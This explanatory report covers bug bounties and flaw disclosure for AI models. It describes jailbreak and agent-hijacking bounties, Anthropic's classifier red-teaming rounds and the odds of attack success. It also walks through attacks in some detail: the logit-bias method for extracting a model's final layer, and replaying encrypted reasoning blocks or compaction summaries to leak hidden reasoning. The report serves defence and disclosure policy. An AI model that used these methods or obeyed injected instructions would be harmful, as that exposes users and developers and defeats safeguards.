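After the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal forum, Leopold Aschenbrenner, an employee, wrote to the board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign states from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking other information. Aschenbrenner called the dismissal politically motivated, and OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to it. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did, so an employee with a similar warning might reasonably keep quiet. California law now protects some AI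 employees who report serious dangers. A company that wants to hear about weak security also needs someone outside its security department to receive those reports and review any investigation of the people who make them.

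## How does a bug bounty for an AI model work?

A bug bounty rewards outsiders who report weak security. Companies developed bounties for ordinary software, and AI developers have copied much of the procedure. But a model's misbehaviour is harder to reproduce, judge and repair than a software fault, so OpenAI and Anthropic now run separate programmes for it.

### The ordinary procedure

OpenAI and Anthropic run their security bounties through Bugcrowd and HackerOne, platforms that many companies use to collect reports from outside testers. The rules Anthropic published in May 2026 are fairly typical.

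The company first sets the scope, the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. Suppose a tester suspects that changing a number in a web address would open another customer's conversation. The tester can create two accounts and try to read one from the other, but must not try to read a stranger's account and must stop once the flaw is proven. Anthropic requires testers to use a HackerOne email address and include their username in every request, which helps its staff tell them from real attackers. It promises not to sue testers who follow the rules.

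The tester then sends a report with exact steps and a working demonstration. Anthropic promises to acknowledge it within three business days, and its engineers try to reproduce the flaw. They can close reports that are purely theoretical, or that a scanner or AI model wrote and nobody checked. If two people report the same flaw, only the first gets paid, and several flaws with one underlying cause earn a single bounty.

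Next, the company rates how serious the flaw is. OpenAI starts from Bugcrowd's standard ratings and adjusts them for likelihood and impact. It then pays the tester, fixes the flaw and eventually lets the tester publish.

Payments have risen a great deal. Fortune (2023) reported that soon after OpenAI launched its bounty in April 2023, it had accepted 14 reports at an average of $1,287.50, and most rewards were between $200 and $300. OpenAI raised the maximum from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to its *Security on the path to AGI*. Since November 2026, a critical vulnerability in a core product such as ChatGPT has earned up to $30,000 before bonuses, according to Pogorelec (2026), *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. An exceptional one earns up to $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a high-quality report and for regular participation.

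A security bounty is a poor test of how well a company protects its weights. Anthropic pays nothing for tricking its employees, breaking into its buildings, working with an insider or hijacking outside software that its programs depend on. These exclusions are reasonable, since no company wants to pay strangers to deceive its staff. But spies and criminals would use these methods, and in 2025 Anthropic listed several of them among the main routes to its weights.

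### Why models need different rules

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a flaw may not show up on every attempt. The Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) launched in March therefore sets a minimum success rate for attacks in which text, such as text on a web page, hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. These attacks must work at least half the time to qualify.

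Even that simple rule takes some care to check. An attack that works half the time has a 38 per cent chance of working four times or fewer in ten tries, so an engineer who tests it ten times may wrongly reject the report. The threshold also excludes attacks that criminals would use. For example, someone who hides an instruction in emails to 1,000 people and succeeds with 10 per cent of them has 100 victims.

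Flaws in a model are also harder to define. Reading a stranger's conversation is a breach whatever the conversation is about, but when a model answers a question about a virus, someone has to decide whether the answer is a textbook summary or real help towards a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore give testers a fixed list of questions that the model should refuse to answer, and Anthropic uses software to measure how informative the answers are. The software might rate a fluent but wrong answer as informative, and a tester with no training in biology could not spot the error.

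Repairs are also less certain. In a 2024 version of its security bounty rules, OpenAI excluded model flaws, writing that they "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. Even a good repair may let some attempts through. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new Anthropic filter blocked one technique "in over 99% of cases". If 1 per cent of attempts still worked, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, unless Anthropic closed the account first.

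Finally, it is hard to tell whether two reports describe the same flaw, because prompts that look quite different may work for the same reason. Anthropic found that many of the techniques testers reported exploited overlapping weaknesses. It pays only for novel ones, so it has to judge how different a variant must be to qualify. If it is too strict, testers will feel cheated and leave, and if it is too generous, it will pay many times for the same weakness.

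### Who pays for what

In August 2024 no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). OpenAI and Anthropic now have one for universal jailbreaks in biology, a narrow class of flaw. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that defeats a model's safeguards, and a universal one works across many harmful requests.

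| Programme | What it covers | Who may take part | Maximum reward | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | Vulnerabilities in products and infrastructure | The public | $172,000 with bonuses | Secret until OpenAI agrees to publication |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, ways round account controls | The public | $7,500 | Largely the same rules as the security bounty |
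| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, security | Vulnerabilities in infrastructure and code | The public, except people under US sanctions | Not given in the rules | Secret until Anthropic confirms in writing |
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks in biology | Accepted applicants | $45,000 in February 2026 | Non-disclosure agreement, even for fixed jailbreaks |

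Two of the maximums are uncertain. OpenAI named no amount when it announced its programme, and the $7,500 figure comes from a summary of press coverage, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Anthropic stated a maximum of $45,000 in its February 2026 risk report, but its undated help page, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, lists $35,000.

OpenAI's safety bounty covers products that act for the user, including its Atlas browser and its coding tool Codex, as SecurityWeek reported. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case, if they lead directly to harm and engineers can take a definite step to fix them. Anthropic has a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks in biology and asks people who find other jailbreaks to email it, but promises no payment through either. Neither company therefore has a standing offer to reward someone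 who gets a chatbot to plan a convincing fraud.

Other large developers had made a similar distinction by the end of 2025, though their terms may have changed since. In October 2025 Google launched a bounty for its AI products, with rewards of up to $30,000. It covered attacks such as a hidden instruction that makes an assistant unlock someone's front door, but excluded jailbreaks, which Google asked people to report through the product itself. Microsoft offered up to $30,000 for vulnerabilities in its Copilot assistants and likewise excluded harmful content on its own. Meta's bounty covered ways of extracting private training data from its language models. In November 2025 Amazon launched an invitation-only bounty for its Nova models that did cover jailbreaks and paid between $200 and $25,000.

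Most of this testing takes place after release, when criminals can use the product too. OpenAI had already released ChatGPT agent when it invited people to attack it in July 2025. Anthropic does more testing before release, but mainly of its filters, and it usually runs a dedicated bounty before changing them significantly. In May 2025, testers attacked filters that Anthropic had not yet deployed, though the model behind them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was already public. This lets Anthropic strengthen a filter before attackers encounter it, but it reveals little about flaws specific to a new model.

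Anthropic and OpenAI are much more secretive about jailbreaks than about ordinary vulnerabilities. In its security bounty, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish what they find and asks only to coordinate the timing. Under its 2024 rules, OpenAI aims to give permission to publish within 90 days. In Anthropic's jailbreak programme, participants may reveal almost nothing except that the programme exists and that they took part. They need permission to describe a jailbreak even after Anthropic has fixed it.

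The difference exists because a corrected line of code is no longer dangerous on that system, whereas a blocked jailbreak may work again with small changes or on another company's model. But the secrecy also keeps independent researchers from checking whether the fix worked.

### Anthropic's tests of its classifiers

Anthropic concentrates on biology because it thinks AI could help someone without expert knowledge make a biological weapon. It expects such a project to take months and to require dozens of answers over several weeks. A trick that works once would help little, so the company worries most about universal jailbreaks that don't make the answers worse. Anthropic acknowledges it may be wrong, because someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help.

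The main defence is a set of constitutional classifiers, separate language models that read users' requests and the main model's answers and block dangerous ones. To build them, Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that describes prohibited uses, clearly acceptable uses and uses in between. It had a model write many examples of each kind, then trained the classifiers to tell them apart.

Anthropic has tested these classifiers on outsiders in four rounds.

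| Round | People and effort | Test | Top prize | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, by invitation | 183 active testers, over 3,000 hours | Ten questions | $15,000 | No universal jailbreak |
| February 2025, open to all | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | Eight questions | $20,000 | Four people passed, one with a universal jailbreak |
| May 2025, by invitation | Not published | Topics related to weapons of mass destruction | $25,000 | A small number of potentially effective jailbreaks |
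| Since May 2025, by application | More than 100 active testers a month | Eight questions | $45,000 in February 2026 | Jailbreaks, number not published |

Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced the 2024 round. Participants got early access to the new safeguards, and the round also covered computer security, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"*. To win, a tester had to get detailed answers to all ten questions with one technique. Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that nobody did this in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of testing.

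The prototype was hard to jailbreak partly because it also refused many harmless requests, and it was expensive to run. The researchers then built a more practical version. Its refusal rate for ordinary requests was only 0.38 percentage points higher than the unprotected model's, and it needed about 24 per cent more computing power. They tested it with 10,000 computer-written jailbreak attempts, and 4.4 per cent succeeded, compared with 86 per cent on the unprotected model.

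In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack a public demonstration of the classifiers for about a week. It offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Four people got through all eight, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in total. The two rounds differed in the filter, the questions and the people who took part, so it is unclear which change mattered. Still, the second round showed that the first result could guarantee little about a version that customers might accept.

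Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced the May round. It ended on 18 May, four days before the company released Claude Opus 4 with the new classifiers. Anthropic reported that this bounty and its other adversarial tests had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had identified fixes that worked.

Participants then moved to the permanent programme. They get free access to a version of the latest model with its current classifiers, and may use it only to try to get answers to questions that Anthropic supplies. Anthropic monitors their attempts and can train its defences on them. It pays on a sliding scale, so testers who get only some of the information still earn money. This keeps people interested even though most will never fully succeed, and it gives Anthropic early warning of techniques that nearly work.

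By February 2026, testers in this programme and others Anthropic had engaged had found several jailbreaks. Most seemed to make the model's answers worse, sometimes much worse, though Anthropic had tested this only to a limited extent. It had fixed all but the most recent, more slowly than it had hoped.

Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak in public circulation since May 2025. This is encouraging, because most companies' unprotected models have well-known ones. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks that people keep private. Anthropic hires firms to search criminal markets for these, but it acknowledged that finding none might only mean the firms had not gained access to the right places.

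### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started its bounty a year after Anthropic. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered a main prize of $25,000 to the first person who found one prompt that made ChatGPT agent answer all ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers, starting from a new chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. Applicants had to describe their experience and submit a short plan, and testing began on 29 July 2025.

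OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered the same prizes for GPT-5, with testing from 16 September. The winning prompt also had to avoid triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), which opened in April, cut the number of questions to five and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex.

OpenAI also dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. Someone who used five prompts, one for each question, would be eligible only for a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion, even though those prompts would give a weapon maker the same answers to those questions as a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is worse in one respect, since it probably also works on questions outside the list.

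In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the reward to $50,000. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, and the programme now covers GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. Applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

In the 2025 agent round and the GPT-5.5 round, that agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Winners could not announce a win without permission, so participants' silence is not evidence that the safeguards held. It is also unclear why OpenAI doubled the reward. It might have wanted people to try harder because nobody was winning, or it might have wanted more testers because the existing ones had proved so useful.

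### What does a bounty without a winner prove?

Suppose n people attack a model, each has the same chance p of success, and their attempts are independent. The chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could be without making that result very surprising, set the chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If n attempts all fail, one can be 95 per cent confident that the success rate is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one winner in a contest of that size more than 95 per cent of the time.

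For the 183 people in Anthropic's 2024 round, 3/n is about 1.6 per cent. A model on the open internet has many more potential attackers than that, and one success is enough if the attacker publishes the method. If the true success rate were 1.6 per cent, 200 attackers of the same ability would have a 96 per cent chance of at least one success.

The calculation also wrongly assumes that attempts are independent. Testers read the same websites and start with the same well-known tricks, so when one fails, others will probably fail for the same reason. If the 183 people were in effect 20 groups whose members all tried the same ideas, n would be 20 and the limit would rise to about 14 per cent. Counting prompts instead of people makes this problem worse. If each person had sent 1,000 prompts, the formula would give a limit of less than 0.002 per cent per prompt, but most of those prompts would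 be small variations on a few ideas.

The attempts also aren't comparable, because some testers try for an evening while others have years of experience and work for weeks. If only ten of the 183 testers were as skilled as the attacker a company worries about, their failure would show only that such an attacker's chance of success was below about 26 per cent. Real attackers may also have more time than testers and can break rules that testers must obey, such as by stealing the login of a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from its filters.

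The test can hide partial successes. If the questions are independent, a jailbreak that works on any given question 70 per cent of the time will get through all ten in a single attempt only about 3 per cent of the time. Its finder may well fail to win, even though an attacker could simply ask again whenever the model refused. Anthropic's sliding scale is more informative than a single prize, provided the company looks at the partial results and not only at the number of winners.

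The target may also change during the contest. When Anthropic trains its classifiers on what testers do, people who start in the third month face stronger defences than people who started in the first. This improves security, but the attempts then do not measure the strength of any one version.

A bounty can refute a claim that safeguards are unbreakable much more easily than it can support one. A single verified universal jailbreak disproves the claim, regardless of the testers' skill or how much they copied one another.

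### Do the rewards match the effort and the danger?

Anthropic's open contest in February 2025 paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, an average of about $15 an hour. Four people shared the money and the other 335 got nothing. In the permanent programme, a tester who estimates a 10 per cent chance of earning the full $45,000 after 200 hours of work can expect $22.50 an hour, plus any payment for partial successes. That is poor pay for an experienced security specialist in the United States, but it may attract students, people in other countries and those who enjoy the puzzle.

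OpenAI's prizes for "the first" universal jailbreak increased the risk for testers, because a tester could find one and still miss the prize if someone else found one a day earlier. Software bounties also carry the risk of duplicates, but a large product has many separate flaws, and each can earn its own payment.

OpenAI's highest reward for a software vulnerability is more than three times its reward for a universal jailbreak in biology, but only exceptional vulnerabilities earn that much. The maximum for other critical vulnerabilities is $30,000 before bonuses, which is less than the biology prize. Payments probably reflect what it takes to attract skilled people at least as much as the harm a flaw could do, so the higher top reward does not mean that OpenAI considers jailbreaks less dangerous.

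By that second measure, the rewards look small. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a jailbreak raised the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million. The expected damage would be $1 million, about 22 times Anthropic's maximum reward. Damage on that scale would fall mostly on people outside the company, so a developer that considered only its own losses would pay too little.

Someone who finds a jailbreak might sell it to criminals instead of reporting it. Anthropic wrote that its bounty may stop working if universal jailbreaks are worth more elsewhere, and it watches for signs of a black market and for a fall in the number of active testers. It also argued that a sale to a weapon maker is unlikely. In its view, the seller would have to find a buyer who would not report the jailbreak to Anthropic, perhaps to claim the bounty, and the buyer would run a greater risk of getting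 caught.

This argument is fairly convincing for small groups with little money. A well-funded terrorist organisation could easily offer more than $45,000, and no realistic bounty could outbid a state. A bounty can still be useful without outbidding them, because most people who find a jailbreak presumably do not want to help anyone build a weapon. Without a reward, they might post it online for fun or recognition, but even a moderate one can make a private report the better choice.

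Much larger rewards would also encourage more people to develop dangerous techniques, and some of those people might keep or sell what they found. Employees who know how the filters work would be tempted to pass hints to a friend outside. The companies have instead raised their rewards in steps. Anthropic's maximum tripled between August 2024 and February 2026.

Testers also want more than money. Security researchers often build careers on the flaws they publish, and the non-disclosure agreements prevent them from publishing. Anthropic could make its programme more attractive, with little downside, by letting winners announce that they won without describing how.

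## What happens after an outsider reports a flaw?

After receiving a report, a company has to check that the flaw is real, fix it, warn anyone else who has the same problem and agree with the finder on when to publish. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder usually gives the company a limited time to do this, often 90 days. With ordinary software, a neutral body can help. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), now part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has taken reports, coordinated repairs among the affected vendors and published advisories. AI developers use some of the same procedures and institutions, but many of these are poorly suited to AI models.

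### From the inbox to a repair

Vendors do not act on every report they receive, and some have no channel for receiving reports. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36 per cent had no such channel. Only 18 per cent explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI.

A reporting channel doesn't guarantee an answer. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper emailed to xAI's safety address in October 2025. The report included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automatic reply. Someone there may have read the email and fixed the problem, but Barton-Cooper had no way of knowing, and so couldn't judge when it would be safe to publish.

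Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits plays a part, because a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. This is plausible in general, but there is no evidence that it explains xAI's silence.

If someone reads the report, they triage it, which means ranking it by urgency and sending it to the right team. An engineer then tries to reproduce the flaw, which requires the exact model version, the settings, the whole conversation and several attempts. Developers also change models and filters without telling the public. If a jailbreak worked on Monday and fails on Friday, the engineer may not know whether the finder exaggerated or a colleague has already blocked it. A useful report therefore gives the date, the number of attempts and how many succeeded.

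Developers can fix a clear flaw very quickly when they trust the finder, though few outsiders have that kind of working relationship with them. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation attacked ChatGPT Agent by combining ordinary software flaws with AI agent hijacking, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled a user's session remotely and impersonated the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

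### Reading a model's weights through its public interface

The clearest example of the whole process involves model weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models without breaking in, by sending ordinary queries and analysing the answers.

To choose its next token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. By that point it has condensed the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. It multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, which has one row for each token:

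scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state. One of Meta's Llama models, for instance, has 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state. The 32,000 scores therefore can't vary independently, and the way they depend on one another reveals information about W.

Suppose a tiny model has three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers, a and b. If the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the scores are a, b and a + b. An outsider who sees the scores (2, 1, 3), (1, 3, 4) and (5, 2, 7) can work out that the third score is always the sum of the first two. Each set of scores is therefore a point on the same plane in three-dimensional space. The plane's two dimensions show that the hidden state has two numbers, and its tilt shows how the rows of W relate to each other.

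With a real model, the researchers collected scores for more than h random prompts, where h is the number of values in the model's hidden state, and put them in one large table. Singular value decomposition can measure how many independent directions the table contains. Answers beyond the first h add only rounding errors, so the singular values drop sharply at that point. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, the drop came at 2,047.

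The same calculation recovers the layer's weights, W, but only multiplied by an unknown h-by-h matrix, G, because many combinations of W and hidden states produce the same scores. After the researchers accounted for G, their recovered weights were nearly identical to OpenAI's.

The researchers knew of no company that showed customers all the scores. OpenAI's interface gave the log probabilities (a form of the scores) of the five most likely tokens, and it let customers add a "logit bias" to make chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used this bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to a fifth for comparison, so they could read four scores per query. For OpenAI's ada model, with a hidden state of 1,024 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, recovering the whole layer takes roughly 1,024 × 50,000 ÷ 4, or 12.8 million queries, but each query was extremely cheap.

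| OpenAI model | Numbers in the hidden state | Cost of finding that number | Cost of recovering the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI confirmed the sizes they had found and asked them not to publish the sizes of the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use.

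A web post also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) gives a timeline. The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They built a working attack in November and sent notices in December to every service they knew to be vulnerable. They also told several popular services that were not, in case a variant of the attack worked there. After the standard 90 days, Google changed its interface, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The researchers published later that month.

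Both companies limited customers' use of logit bias and log probabilities in the same query. The attack was still possible but more expensive, because the researchers' best method without log probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped all their attacks, but some customers had good reasons to use it. Anthropic had never offered the feature, so its models were not vulnerable to this attack.

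Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract a second layer, because the calculations before the last one are not simple multiplications. The information they extracted was of little immediate use to a thief, although the size of the hidden state gives a clue to the size of the whole model. The attack still matters for the promise to protect weights, because limits on staff access and outgoing data would not have prevented it. The weakness came from a feature that was a minor convenience for customers. It affected only models that outsiders could query, so models used only inside the company were safe from it.

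Another research group found the same weakness at about the same time. That supports the decision to publish, since someone with worse intentions could have found it too.

### Two leaks of hidden reasoning

Disclosure went less smoothly in 2026, when researchers found ways to read the private reasoning of leading models. A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers. Developers hide most of this text, partly because it includes the failed attempts and corrections that a finished answer leaves out, which make it excellent material for distillation. To avoid storing the hidden text, they encrypt it and send it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request.

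In May the cryptographer Matthew Green showed that these encrypted blocks also worked outside their original conversation. Green's *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) describes this as a weekend hobby project that mostly exposed no very exciting vulnerability. The companies seem to have agreed, since by Green's account they did not acknowledge "any security implications arising from side channels or replay attacks".

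Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, turned the observation into a working attack on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company. The weaker model could read the reasoning and had fewer safeguards against repeating it. The flaw also endangered customers, because developers who use the models often publish session logs without knowing what the encrypted blocks contain. From 315,320 such blocks, the researchers recovered 182 credentials, such as passwords and access keys, and 367 pieces of personal information, some of it from synthetic test data.

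The researchers told the three companies, as well as Microsoft and Hugging Face, before publishing in August. All the model providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the attacks stopped working.

OpenAI's repair was incomplete. That same month, researchers at the security firm Xint found another way to get at the reasoning (Becker, 2026, *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling*). OpenAI had blocked the transfer of reasoning from one model to another, but the block did not cover the encrypted summaries produced by compaction, a feature in which a model shortens a long conversation. Xint could get the reasoning into a summary and have a different model reveal it.

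OpenAI confirmed the flaw, deployed a fix on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Xint published its account three days later. OpenAI did not publicly describe the fix. Mascellino (2026) notes in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that Xint's account included no statement from the company.

| | Carlini and colleagues | Panfilov and colleagues | Xint |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leaked | One layer of weights | Hidden reasoning | Hidden reasoning |
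| Developers known to be affected | OpenAI, Google | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | OpenAI |
| Working attack | November 2023 | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| Repair | By 3 March 2024 | By August 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| Publication | March 2024 | August 2026 | 26 October 2026 |

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes a campaign to extract protected reasoning. It began in the first week of July, about five weeks after Green's post. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing the reasoning, without breaking the encryption. OpenAI did not link the campaign to Green's discovery, so a faster response in May might not have prevented it. But the companies had at least a month's warning that the blocks were less secure than they looked.

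OpenAI gave more details in November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that the success rate of such extraction in the company's internal tests fell from 54 per cent with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's interface now also drops the hidden reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message.

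A distiller needs a great many examples, so a low success rate is more reassuring here than for a jailbreak that helps someone build a weapon, where one success may be enough. If the internal test resembles real attacks, collecting 100,000 examples would take about 185,000 attempts at the old rate and 50 million at the new one. O'Shei objects that customers need the hidden reasoning too, because it is often the earliest sign that an AI agent is going wrong.

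### Numbers and scores made for software

These leaks resembled ordinary vulnerabilities in that people obtained information a company had tried to keep confidential. Most jailbreaks don't expose confidential information, so the standard tools for recording and ranking vulnerabilities suit them poorly.

One tool is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public list that gives each vulnerability a number. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), the analyst Jerry Gamblin stressed that the list exists to solve a naming problem. If a hospital and a software vendor use the same number, they know they are discussing the same flaw. An entry usually identifies the affected products and versions, so customers know what to update.

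Jailbreaks are hard to describe in the CVE system, which assigns numbers to software vulnerabilities. Customers cannot update a model that runs on the developer's servers, and the developer may change it at any time without changing its name. It is also unclear whether ten differently worded prompts that exploit one weakness should get ten CVE numbers or one. Finally, CVE defines a vulnerability by its effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, meaning that someone reads data, alters it or stops a system from working, and a jailbreak may do none of these.

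The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates severity from 0 to 10 based on the same three effects. If a jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to produce a nerve agent, nobody has read private data, nothing has changed on the server and the service still works. The assessor would have to enter "none" for all three effects. The resulting score of zero would be lower than the score for a software flaw that exposes one unimportant file, however many people the instructions could kill.

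Developers therefore use their own severity scales. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that companies often keep these scales secret, apply different standards and have a motive to play down successful attacks on their own safeguards. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, which partly addresses these problems for hacking. Anthropic published it after the US government cut off access to its Claude Fable 5 model over an alleged jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for other catastrophic risks.

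### Why other developers need to know

A flaw in one company's model is often present in another's. Developers train on much of the same public text, use similar methods to teach models to refuse, and copy one another's product designs. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all gave customers encrypted reasoning, so the same attack idea worked against all three. Developers also build on each other's models, and a model adapted from a public one may inherit its weaknesses.

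*Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". At present, the finder has to do much of the coordinating. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, estimate that reporting one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find the non-disclosure agreements at OpenAI and Anthropic ambiguous about whether someone who submits a jailbreak to a bounty may also tell other organisations.

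Telling more companies also makes it harder to agree on a publication date. If five developers each independently have a 90 per cent chance of finishing a repair within 90 days, the chance that all five finish in time is 59 per cent. If any of them is late, the finder must either wait for the slowest or publish while some users are still exposed. There may be no good date for public weights, because the developer cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

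### Proposals for a shared system

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed three remedies in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025): standardised flaw reports, broad disclosure programmes with legal safe harbours for researchers, and shared infrastructure to coordinate the distribution of reports. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) compares the approach to "white-hat" hacking, in which people look for weaknesses so that they get fixed.

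Longpre and others have since built a working version. *FLARE-AI* (2026) presents an open-source reporting tool and a survey of 12 existing systems, and concludes that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" its software equivalent. The existing systems were hard to find, vague about what they accepted and inconsistent in the information they required. The new tool shows up to 30 relevant questions but requires answers to only six. Reporters do not have to decide beforehand whether something counts as a vulnerability. The tool then produces a machine-readable file and suggests where to send it, including to developers, public incident databases and CERT/CC.

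The tool launched on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It is connected to CERT/CC, among others. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms* says that specialists there will review the reports and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also issue CVE numbers, though presumably only for flaws that meet the CVE definition.

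The standard form now exists, and an established centre has started to accept it. Anthropic and Google advised on its design, but that does not commit them to act on the reports they receive. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose going further, with a clearinghouse that would grade jailbreaks itself, tell all affected developers and governments at once, set a limited period of secrecy and pay rewards from a common fund. Nobody has set up such a body. It would need excellent security, because it would hold working jailbreaks for many of the world's most capable models.

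Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) concentrated on what each company could do. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* explores how far cybersecurity methods can be applied to AI safeguards. Professional Security reported that the two bodies started from the NCSC's existing toolkit for vulnerability disclosure and suggested good practice for "safeguard bypass" bounties and disclosure programmes. They also drew on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that they considered OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties a potentially useful strategy.

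Companies have adopted this approach unevenly. OpenAI and Anthropic run permanent bounties for biological jailbreaks. Anthropic has also opened an unpaid programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from Fable 5. Anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, and participants can tell other affected developers and publish after agreeing on the timing. These terms are close to normal practice in software and suggest that Anthropic could relax its secrecy elsewhere, although details of a biological jailbreak may stay dangerous for longer. Google, Meta and xAI still exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

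Companies share some information about flaws privately. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an agreement that lets members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind exchange information about jailbreaks. Outsiders have no figures on how the agreement is used, so they can't tell whether a report to one member reliably reaches the rest.

### Too many reports

All these proposals would make reporting easier, but in 2026 many security teams already had more reports than they could read. AI tools had made it easy to search code for vulnerabilities and even easier to write a convincing report about one that did not exist.

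More than 700 people from 70 countries registered for the CVE Program's July forum on the problem. Some participants described report volumes at least ten times higher than before and single batches containing hundreds of issues. They also described large backlogs in checking reports and publishing records, missed repair deadlines, and burnout. A minority had noticed no meaningful change. Participants chose to attend, and many handle reports for a living, so their accounts may overstate the average change.

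The reports have become harder to judge, too. Early AI-written submissions were often obviously bad. Many now look professional but cite functions that do not exist, exaggerate severity or describe harmless behaviour. Some participants thought quality had recently improved, especially in the demonstrations that accompany reports, but most of them still had more work than before.

A team can find fewer real flaws when it receives more reports. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week and receives exactly 50, of which 20 are valid. Then the volume rises to 500 a week, of which 100 are valid. If the team picks 50 at random, it will find about ten real flaws a week, half as many as before, although outsiders are reporting five times as many. After four weeks, 1,800 reports will be unchecked, about 360 of them valid.

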